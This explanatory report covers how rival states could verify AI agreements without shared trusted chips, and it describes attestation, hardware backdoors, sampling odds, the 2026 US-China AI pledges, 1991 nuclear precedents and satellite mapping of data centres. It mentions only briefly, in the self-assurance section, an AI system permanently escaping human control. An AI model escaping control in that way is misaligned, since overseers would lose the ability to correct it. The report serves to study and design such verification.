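# International AI agreements that do not depend on hardware trusted by both sides

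## What a hardware anchor does and why rivals may refuse to share one

In an international AI agreement, states accept limits or duties in how they develop and use artificial intelligence. For example, a government might promise not to train models above a certain size, or to test every powerful model for dangerous knowledge before releasing it. A rival that cannot check such a promise has little reason to match it, because a state that holds back alone may fall behind. Most proposals for checking start with AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large models. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide.

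Some proposals also take evidence from the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals and found that four include verification mechanisms built into the chip and seven send in human inspectors. Evidence from a chip persuades only those who trust the chip, and there is little such trust between the United States and China. How much the two countries could agree on without that trust depends on what they want to check.

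### A computation that nobody else saw

Suppose states A and B have agreed that neither will train a model using more than a set amount of computation. A owns a data centre with 50,000 AI chips and declares that for three months the chips only answered customers' requests. B suspects a forbidden training run. Satellite images show B a large building and its cooling equipment, and may let B guess how many chips are inside, but they do not show what the chips computed. As Harack, Trager and colleagues pointed out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), general-purpose hardware can run many kinds of calculation for many purposes, so B cannot tell from the site's size and equipment whether A broke the agreement.

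*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security, calling the party whose conduct is in question the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. In a mutual agreement each state is both, so a device that reassures a state when it is checking the other side may alarm it when it is being checked.

A could end the argument by opening all its files, but those files hold its models, its methods and its customers' data. A cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, partly solves this problem. To make one, A runs a file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string. In practice nobody can find two different files that give the same string.

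Say A's record for 3 March is "all chips: customer requests, model 7". A adds a long random number to the record so that B cannot discover the contents by trying out likely sentences. A then computes the string, perhaps 64 characters long, and sends only the string to B. In June B asks to see the record for 3 March. A hands over the record and the random number, B repeats the calculation, and the strings match. If A had changed "model 7" to "model 8" after sending the string, B would have got a completely different one. B only needs to ask for a few of the ninety days, so A reveals little, and A cannot know in advance which days B will choose.

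The record could still be false, because A could have written a false one on 3 March and committed to that. The string shows that A has not altered the record since, but something else has to connect the record to what the chips did.

### From secret key to signed report

A hardware anchor is meant to supply that connection. It is a chip or device whose signed reports others accept as true because they trust how its maker designed and built it. Engineers call it a root of trust. The signed report, called an attestation, describes what the device is and what software it runs. The process has four steps.

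1. During manufacture the maker puts a secret key, in effect a very long random number, into the chip. The maker also issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but producing a signature takes the secret one.
2. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of the software it is about to run. Engineers call this a measurement. A related feature, secure boot, stops the chip from starting any system software that lacks approval.
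3. The chip puts the measurement into a report and signs the report with its secret key. The report can also contain commitments to the code and data of a particular job.
4. The verifier checks the signature, checks the maker's certificate, and compares the measurement with that of software which both states examined beforehand.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes much the same procedure for commercial AI systems, using role names from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. For arms control, Baker and colleagues sketch a more demanding version in which chips certify that a given model came from given code and data, and the prover cannot omit a certificate undetected. B would then have its answer about 3 March. The record would come from the chips that did the work, and A's staff could not have edited it.

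Much of the technology is already on sale. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of confidential computing, a feature that lets Nvidia's recent AI chips run an agreed program on private data and certify the result without exposing the data. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried an evaluation that works in a similar way. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is among the firms that have built or announced their own versions.

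By step 4, however, B is relying on several things it has not verified. A valid signature proves only that someone with the secret key signed. If the maker kept a copy of the key, or its government obtained one, either could sign reports of computations that never took place, and those reports would pass every check. B is also assuming that the circuits in step 2 measure the software that really runs. Finally, the maker normally decides which software counts as approved, though Baker and colleagues think the verifier could take over that power by having the old approval keys revoked. The first two assumptions concern what happened in a factory, so if either is false, changing the keys later cannot fix the problem.

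Using chips made by B's own manufacturer does not quite solve the problem either. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, notes that attestation in today's secure chips is rooted in the manufacturer and that the chips do not withstand physical attack. As the prover, A has the chips in its own building, along with laboratories and plenty of time. If A's engineers can extract a key, A can forge the chips' reports. B would need guards, cameras or seals around the chips as well as confidence in their maker.

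### Why a rival may not believe

These features have a mixed security record even when their maker is not hostile. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in products of this type made by Intel and its competitor AMD. They also cite a 2020 case in which a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high certification. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial AI, but would not bet on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

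Those flaws were accidental, but a rival worries more about deliberate ones. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in a chip, mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. The companies that carry out those stages must obey their own governments, as Nvidia must in the US and Huawei in China. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors.

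Inspecting finished chips offers only limited assurance. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit of AI computing, has 80 billion transistors. Harack and colleagues judge it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and the techniques that might do it destroy the chip. Inspectors could still destroy a small sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they review the designs and then test a few randomly selected chips to confirm that the factory followed them. A chip that passed before being taken apart could serve as a reference for comparing the others. This approach would catch crude tampering across a whole product line, but it would be much worse at catching a change to a handful of chips or one that leaves the visible layout intact.

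*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures and finds that no single one gives sufficient protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) draws on that survey to list the most troubling attacks. These include adding a malicious block of circuitry bought from an outside designer, altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside the finished package. Nobody can patch any of these once the chips are in use.

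The verifier fears that the chip will sign false reports for the prover, while the prover fears that it will leak secrets or stop working on the verifier's command. If a data centre in China runs on Huawei chips, Washington has reason to doubt what they report. If it runs on Nvidia chips, Washington may be satisfied, but Beijing then has reason to worry about what else they transmit. A data centre in Texas raises the same problem with the countries and chipmakers reversed.

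Some researchers think that rivals could build this trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the country behind a design share its documents and source code and review each design decision with the other side's experts. They would investigate any choice that nobody could justify and correct flaws in the next generation. Ilhan and colleagues favour several layers of protection together with neutral verification authorities. These ideas are reasonable for a future chip, and more so for a small, simple device made on older production lines, but they do little for chips already installed, which left the factory with no foreign observer present. Harack and colleagues expect that new on-chip mechanisms would need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI computing, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just four million H100s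 would cost $120 billion. In the closest precedent, nuclear arms control specialists have worked for decades on electronics that both sides could trust, with very little success.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Even if both sides trusted a hardware anchor, they could use it to answer only the first of two questions that arise in every agreement on AI computing. The first is whether a state used its declared chips for the workloads it reported and nothing else. The second is whether the state also has undeclared computing, such as a data centre it never mentioned.

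Anchors are well suited to the first question but close to useless for the second, because a chip in a secret facility sends the verifier no report, so the anchor gives no sign that the chip exists. A partial exception would be chips designed to stop working without a regularly renewed licence, since a hidden stock of them would soon become worthless. Baker and colleagues, who discuss this option, note that somebody would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters whose chips lack the licence requirement. Finding them would again require a search for hidden computing.

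Harack and colleagues observe that a state can show what a known team or site is doing far more easily than it can show that no other team or site exists. It helps that the supply of AI chips is finite. If A is known to have bought a million and can account for 950,000, at most 50,000 of them are being used for something else. But if A also made chips secretly or smuggled them in, the total would be too low and more chips could be hidden. The task also gets harder as developers learn to reach a given capability with less computation, because a smaller facility is then enough for a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that searching for hidden capacity will become unworkable before either monitoring known chips or tracking new ones does.

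### Four grades of shared trust

How much a plan asks rivals to believe about each other's hardware can be graded from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Whose hardware must a state believe? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody's; there is no hardware evidence | Satellite images, human inspectors, informants |
| 1 | Only its own | Each state checks the same result on its own computers |
| 2 | One state accepts a device that only the other trusts | A state buys foreign chips that report back to the seller's side |
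| 3 | Both states trust the same device | A jointly approved monitoring chip in both countries' data centres |

A plan's grade depends on which of its essential parts requires the most trust. If inspectors would be enough and a monitoring chip only saves them travel, the plan is grade 0. Cankaya and colleagues aim for grade 1, with a design that does not require both sides to trust any single processor. Grade 2 covers asymmetric deals, in which one side accepts the other's monitoring in return for something it wants. The grades measure how much trust plans require, not their quality, so a grade 3 plan might give excellent evidence and still never come into force.

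### How much detection is enough

Evidence short of certainty can still be useful. Cryptographers had usually assumed that participants either follow the rules and merely snoop, or will do anything at all. In 2007, *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, described an opponent who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this was a fair description of much business, politics and diplomacy. Against such an opponent, a system only has to catch any attempt to cheat with at least some known probability, which they called the deterrence factor. Accepting less than certainty also reduces computation. Their basic protocol catches a cheat half the time, and its simplest variant takes about twice as much work as a protocol with no protection against active cheating.

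A treaty deters cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating. If a state would gain 10 units of advantage from a violation and lose 40 from exposure, the chance of detection has to be above 10/40, or 25%. This assumes that the state keeps its gain after exposure. If exposure wiped out the gain, the threshold would be 20%, but a state that has trained a forbidden model can probably keep a copy, so 25% is the safer figure.

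Random checks can reach such levels with little effort, at least for declared computing. If a fraction *p* of a state's records is false and the verifier tests *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which one record in a thousand is false. In that case, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting, however many records there are in total. By the same formula, 288 checks would raise the chance above 25%. Detection also becomes more likely the longer a violation has to continue. If the risk of discovery is 10% each month, independent of other months, a violation that lasts a year has about a 72% chance of being discovered.

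The condition fails when the gain from a violation is too large. If a government would gain 60 from a violation and lose 40 if caught, even certain detection does not deter it. A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting military dominance may see its choice in roughly those terms, and better verification alone will not change its mind. The other states would have to increase what it loses if caught, or find the violation early enough to stop it.

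Baker and colleagues reason that a regime's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, since a rational violator chooses the route least likely to be discovered. Suppose the state with 10 to gain and 40 to lose faces a 96% chance that anchors expose misuse of its declared chips, but only a 10% chance that the other side finds a secret data centre. The expected penalty is 38.4 for misusing the declared chips and 4 for building the secret site. Since 4 is less than the gain of 10, the state builds the secret site, even if every declared chip has a perfect anchor.

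## Pledges that each government checks for itself

The United States and China reached agreements on AI in 2026, but these contain no limit on computing and no means of checking anything. Neither government has to trust a chip, an inspector or a satellite image, so the agreements are at grade 0. This is probably one reason both governments could accept them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

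Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May they agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A first exchange took place in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng were negotiating trade shortly before the September summit.

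After Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own list of results. Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes slightly different wording from each. The White House wrote that the countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council wrote that the two sides agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026".

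The different names probably do not change what the dialogue covers, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. They are still a little awkward, because the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but the official Chinese list, printed in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only "AI".

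More seriously, neither government defined an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Before the summit, the US had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, the sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough for an alert, and China did not want one government to set the threshold alone.

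The November round was supposed to deal with such questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Chinese state media, cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators who said time had been short in September and the two countries would take up specifics in November. The commentary proposed a shared grading of risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control over a model. It also proposed rules for which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens when a government fails to report. In a speech on 10 November, covered in ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

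It is unclear whether the dialogue then met. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for that month. By early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session or published a definition of an incident, a reporting deadline or a list of contacts. A week before Caixin's article, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

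The Shenzhen meeting produced two looser understandings. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described the other understanding, on military AI, in a 20 November television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower because it leaves out small operations and everything after the launch. Both versions go beyond what Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, which was human control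 over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### What a breach would look like

| Pledge | What would break it | Could the other side see this? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue on AI | A government cancels or stops attending | Yes, at once |
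| Use the channel for AI incidents | A government keeps a serious incident to itself | Only if the effects cross the border or somebody talks |
| Exchange methods for testing models | A government holds back its best tests | Hardly ever |
| Keep humans involved in major military operations | An AI system launches an operation, or a human approves it without a real chance to refuse | It would see the operation but not how the decision came about |
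| Have "minimum guardrails" | Nobody has said | No, because there is no standard to compare conduct with |

A near miss in spring 2026 illustrates how little the other side might notice. According to a CNN report based on four sources and retold by Huxiu, an analyst at the US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter.

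If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have seen American soldiers on a Chinese ship, but it would not have known that a chatbot's mistake had sent them there. Because the boarding did not happen, China had nothing to see until CNN published the story. It is unclear whether the US would have had to report such an event through the new channel, which does not define an incident. The pledge on military AI would not have helped much either, because humans were involved at every stage of the operation and for a while believed the chatbot's output.

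A rule about human involvement would have to be far more specific to exclude this. It might require a second analyst to check the original evidence before any armed operation that relies on an AI report. The US military could enforce such a rule on itself quite easily. If the Pentagon published the rule, China could confirm that it exists but not that anyone follows it.

### Restraint that pays on its own

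If a government has its own reasons to keep a promise, it matters less that its rival cannot check. The government then only needs to know whether its own companies and agencies are complying. This is called self-assurance, in which a government checks its own systems with devices it trusts and does not have to convince anyone else.

In the US, self-assurance might mean that AI companies declare their large training runs, American inspectors visit the data centres, and signed reports from Nvidia's chips confirm the declarations. China could do the same with its own inspectors and Huawei's chips. This system is grade 1 because each state trusts only its own hardware. It largely removes the fear that a foreign maker has hidden circuits in the chips, since the US has legal power over Nvidia and China has it over Huawei. A company could still tamper with the chips in its building, but it would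 face its own country's police and courts, and few companies have the resources of a hostile state.

Self-assurance lets a government see what its developers are doing, but whether it then holds them back depends on what it expects to gain and lose. Suppose that a project carries a 10% chance of a loss of 100 to the state that runs it, and that the state would lose an advantage worth 6 by giving it up. The expected loss from going ahead is 10% × 100 = 10, which is more than 6, so the state does better by holding back. This is true whenever the chance of disaster is above 6%. If the chance is only 4%, the expected loss is 4 and the state does better by going ahead.

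This calculation leaves out the rival's choice. A rival project may harm the state, but by assumption the harm is the same whether or not the state runs its own project. At a 10% risk, the state is therefore better off holding back whatever the rival does.

That assumption is a strong one. Falling behind a rival that has gone ahead may well hurt more than giving up a lead over a rival that has not. Say restraint costs 6 if the rival also holds back, but 12 if the rival goes ahead. The state's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is:

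- Above 12%, it holds back in either case, and self-assurance is enough.
- Between 6% and 12%, it wants to hold back only if the rival does, so it needs evidence about the rival.
- Below 6%, it goes ahead even if it is certain of the rival's restraint, unless somebody penalises it for doing so.

Verification is most valuable in the middle range, where both states would like to stop and each is afraid of being the only one.

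The calculation also changes if the disaster would strike everyone and could happen only once, as when an AI system permanently escapes human control. Suppose again that a state loses 6 by holding back, and that one rival is already running an independent 10% risk of such a disaster. The state's own 10% risk matters only in the 90% of cases where the rival's project does not end in disaster, so going ahead adds 10% × 90% = 9 percentage points to the danger, or an expected loss of 9. The state still does better by holding back. If five rivals are each running that risk, the state's project adds only 10% × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 points, and the state does slightly better by going ahead. Restraint out of self-interest therefore gets harder to sustain as more competitors enter the race, even though the danger to the world grows.

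Both governments have publicly spoken as if the risk were low. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy", and Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of fearmongering, although *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* also describes a later softening on both sides. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation that suppresses the technology. On this evidence, it would be unwise to expect either government to stop training larger models out of caution alone, though they may think differently in private.

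Keeping humans in charge of military operations is a better candidate for this kind of pledge. No commander wants to start a war because of a software error, and when there are hours to decide, having a person review the decision has almost no disadvantage. The senior analyst who stopped the boarding of the cargo ship was protecting American interests at least as much as Chinese ones. Human review becomes a greater disadvantage when decisions have to be made in seconds, as when defending a ship against a swarm of drones. A military that thinks its rival has removed humans from such decisions will be tempted to do the same, and the rival cannot easily prove that it has not.

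The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected may be useful because a government that receives a good test can run it on its own computers, against its own companies' models, and believe the result. If the result raises the government's estimate of the danger from 4% to 10%, it has a reason for restraint that does not depend on trusting the sender. It would first want to check the test for malicious code and for questions chosen to frighten it, but its experts can read a set of questions and a few thousand lines of software far more easily than the circuits of a modern chip.

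### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The best-known case of rivals cutting their arsenals without agreed inspection is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use in battle rather than against distant cities, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush called on the Soviet Union to do the same but did not hold back the American steps until it answered.

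Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a similar list that also included nuclear land mines. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet pledges for Russia the following January. The exchange took about four months. The two countries had spent nine years negotiating the START treaty on long-range weapons, which they signed in July 1991 and which did provide for inspections.

Both countries did much of what they had promised. The US finished its withdrawals by mid-1992, including all its nuclear weapons in South Korea. The Pentagon later disclosed that the number of American tactical weapons had fallen by about 90% between 1991 and 2009. Russia had moved the tactical warheads in Ukraine and the other former Soviet republics back to its own territory by May 1992.

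Much less is known about what happened to the warheads after that. Ukraine halted its shipments for some weeks in March 1992 because it had no guarantee that Russia would destroy the warheads. Russia later said it had cut its tactical stock by three quarters, but never published the starting figure. Outside estimates for 1991 run from about 12,000 to more than 21,000, so a cut of three quarters could have left anything from 3,000 to over 5,000. More recent American estimates are lower, at 1,000 to 2,000, and no foreign inspector has counted the warheads. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, expressed considerable concern that Russia had not fully kept its pledges. Russia maintained that it had taken the steps out of goodwill and had not been obliged to take them.

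The pledges worked best where the weapons had become a burden to their owners. With Germany reunified and the Warsaw Pact gone, American nuclear artillery shells had hardly any targets left except the territory of friends or new democracies. The Soviet leadership had thousands of small warheads scattered across a country that was breaking up. Each side gave up almost no advantage and got rid of a large risk, so each had reason to act whatever the other did. Tactical weapons later became more valuable to Russia as its conventional forces declined, and the doubts about its compliance concern those weapons. Advanced AI is less suited to such pledges than the artillery shells of 1991 were, because both governments expect its value to rise.

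### A limit that AI companies would measure themselves

Companies can make pledges of this kind too. For example, the leading AI developers could agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, which a company could exceed only after showing adequate safeguards. They would need a measure of capability that each company could apply to its own models, and perplexity is one candidate.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it assigned probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, if the model gave the four words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if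 it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

The measure is attractive for a pledge without shared hardware because it is a single number that any company can calculate quickly on its own machines. It also tends to fall steadily as models get larger and train on more data, so it could give some warning that a limit is near.

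Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Suppose a company adds a small program that halves every probability its model assigns and spreads the rest evenly over the model's vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. A reported perplexity of 4 would rise to almost 8. The model would still rank the possible next words in the same order, and the company could remove the program after the test. An outside examiner with access to the model would probably notice the change, but a competitor who receives only the perplexity figure would not.

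Perplexity would be a doubtful measure even if every company were honest, because it misses much of what makes models capable. Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would probably push companies towards more of this training. They could then all stay within the limit while their models kept improving at the tasks that worry people most.

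A better measure might solve that problem, but companies would still find it hard to believe a competitor's number, especially when the competitor is in another country. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same courts, and a regulator could one day audit both. No court or regulator has that power over both an American and a Chinese company.

### Where cheating brings an advantage

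Sceptics of unverified pledges can point to the Soviet Union's broken promise to give up biological weapons. In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up America's biological weapons, which his advisers thought had little military value. Three years later the two superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet government, which saw more value in the weapons, secretly expanded its programme after signing, and Russia admitted this only in 1992. Each country behaved as its own estimate of the advantage would have suggested, even though both had signed the same treaty.

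The Soviet case is also relevant to the incident channel. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade, because the truth would have exposed the forbidden programme. A government whose secret AI project goes wrong would have the same reason to stay silent. The channel is therefore likely to work for accidents that cause little embarrassment or that the other side is about to discover anyway, but to fail for accidents that reveal a violation.

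Defenders of such pledges reply that the pledges are valuable for what they may lead to. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggest an effort to make stability between China and the United States more durable. Officials who have handled a minor incident together know whom to call about a major one, and they have had to agree on what some terms mean. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up is a loose precedent. Less than two months after that agreement, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

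But the hotline did not cause that treaty, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside. The initiatives of 1991 are a less encouraging precedent. They opened the way to cooperation in which the United States paid for equipment to help Russia move and store warheads safely, but 35 years later no treaty limits tactical nuclear weapons. The US government also wants to limit how far the AI dialogue goes. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

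Even so, the channel requires little of either government, and the two could make it much more useful without revealing any secrets. They could start by agreeing on a written list of the incidents that each must report and a deadline for the first call. Trump and Xi will have another opportunity to do this when they meet in Miami in mid-December.

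## Finding large data centres from outside

A limit on computing would be easier for a rival to check from outside than a pledge about military decisions, because large amounts of computing need large buildings, a great deal of electricity and cooling equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their 1972 agreements on nuclear missiles without sending inspectors. Each counted the other's missile silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide what was being counted. Diplomats call such methods national technical means, a term that covers whatever a state can observe without the other side's cooperation, mainly by satellite or by intercepting signals.

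These methods are also at grade 0. The best public test of them on AI comes from Epoch AI, a research group that maps large AI data centres from satellite images and public documents. A major power has better satellites than Epoch can hire, as well as spies and intercepted messages, so it could find at least as much as Epoch has.

### From a news report to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news article or a social media post. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land and recognised the design of the buildings there from an Amazon site in Indiana.

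Three things around the building distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects it to the electricity grid. In China the substation is often under a roof, but the cables leaving it are still visible.

The cooling units also indicate how much computing the building can do, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Epoch's estimate has four steps.

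1. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then gives the heat that each unit can remove.
2. They add up the units and subtract an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, the electricity available to the computers and their network.
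3. Unless the owner has disclosed which chips it uses, they infer the type from what it had bought about three months before the building opened.
4. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. Where Epoch has no data sheet for the server, it assumes 1.74 times the chip's own rating.

Suppose the cooling units imply 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and the chips are rated at 1,000 watts each. Each chip then needs 1,740 watts, so the building can hold about 57,000 of them. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, the site is equivalent to roughly 144,000 H100s.

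The cooling model's estimates have been fairly close to the reference values where Epoch could check them. For one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit. In other comparisons, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 MW is between 71 and 140 MW.

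The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was implausibly high for its size, because its analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another. A different problem is that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. The absence of visible cooling therefore doesn't rule out a large AI data centre, though Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

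Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that the map covered 13 American sites at launch, with about 15% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported 44% at 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and has spent less time on those below 100 MW. The figure therefore partly reflects how much work a small group has had time to do. Epoch believes that few sites larger than the ones it has found remain undiscovered.

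Most large data centres are in the United States, where local governments publish building permits and companies promote their projects to investors. China can probably learn more about American data centres from such sources than the US can learn about Chinese ones.

### Observing Huawei's site at Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied Epoch's method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The site has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably do not contain powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense rows of cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

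The images also contained clues about which buildings were running. Water vapour hung above one building's cooling towers. On others, the fans had coloured ghosts, which appear when the blades are turning because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown such signs.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry lists the three running buildings at 170 MW, after a reduction for empty racks, because reports suggest that only about 76% of the racks in the area are in use. Huawei's sales over the period imply about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model. Together they come to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

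This estimate is precise enough for an American official to be confident that Horinger is far behind the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times as much computing power. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. But if a treaty limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the estimate would be too imprecise to show whether Huawei was complying.

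Some of the evidence came from Chinese sources. Huawei documents indicated that the site has servers designed for large AI models, and a local government announced in September that the fourth building had passed a completion check. A government that wanted to hide a data centre would not publish such information. Without it, satellite images would still show the buildings and cooling towers, but the estimate of the chips inside would be much rougher.

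SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on data centres, has mapped China more widely. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes the firm's database of more than 1,000 Chinese data centres. It also notes that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, so finding individual buildings appears to be easier than agreeing on their combined capacity.

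Outside observation gives early warning. Workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. A state that photographed the area every few months would have had more than a year to ask what the site was for.

### Whether a site is running

Ordinary satellite photographs show construction better than what happens afterwards, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Once a building is finished, little changes outside except the number of parked cars. Photographs can still expose false claims about construction progress. On 21 April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed parts of the foundations still missing, and the steelwork was only nearing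 completion in August.

Thermal cameras give more direct evidence of activity because they record heat. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Active chillers and transformers stood out from dormant ones, so an observer could tell which parts of the site were in use. The company was advertising its product, but the principle is sound, because a data centre that draws 100 MW has to give off about 100 MW of heat somewhere.

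Thermal imaging would be most useful for checking an agreement to switch a site off. If every chiller at a large data centre is cold in repeated images, the site is almost certainly not doing much. A few racks left running in one corner would be much harder to notice. The heat also does not reveal what the computers are for, because a bitcoin mine and an AI data centre using the same amount of power give off the same amount of heat.

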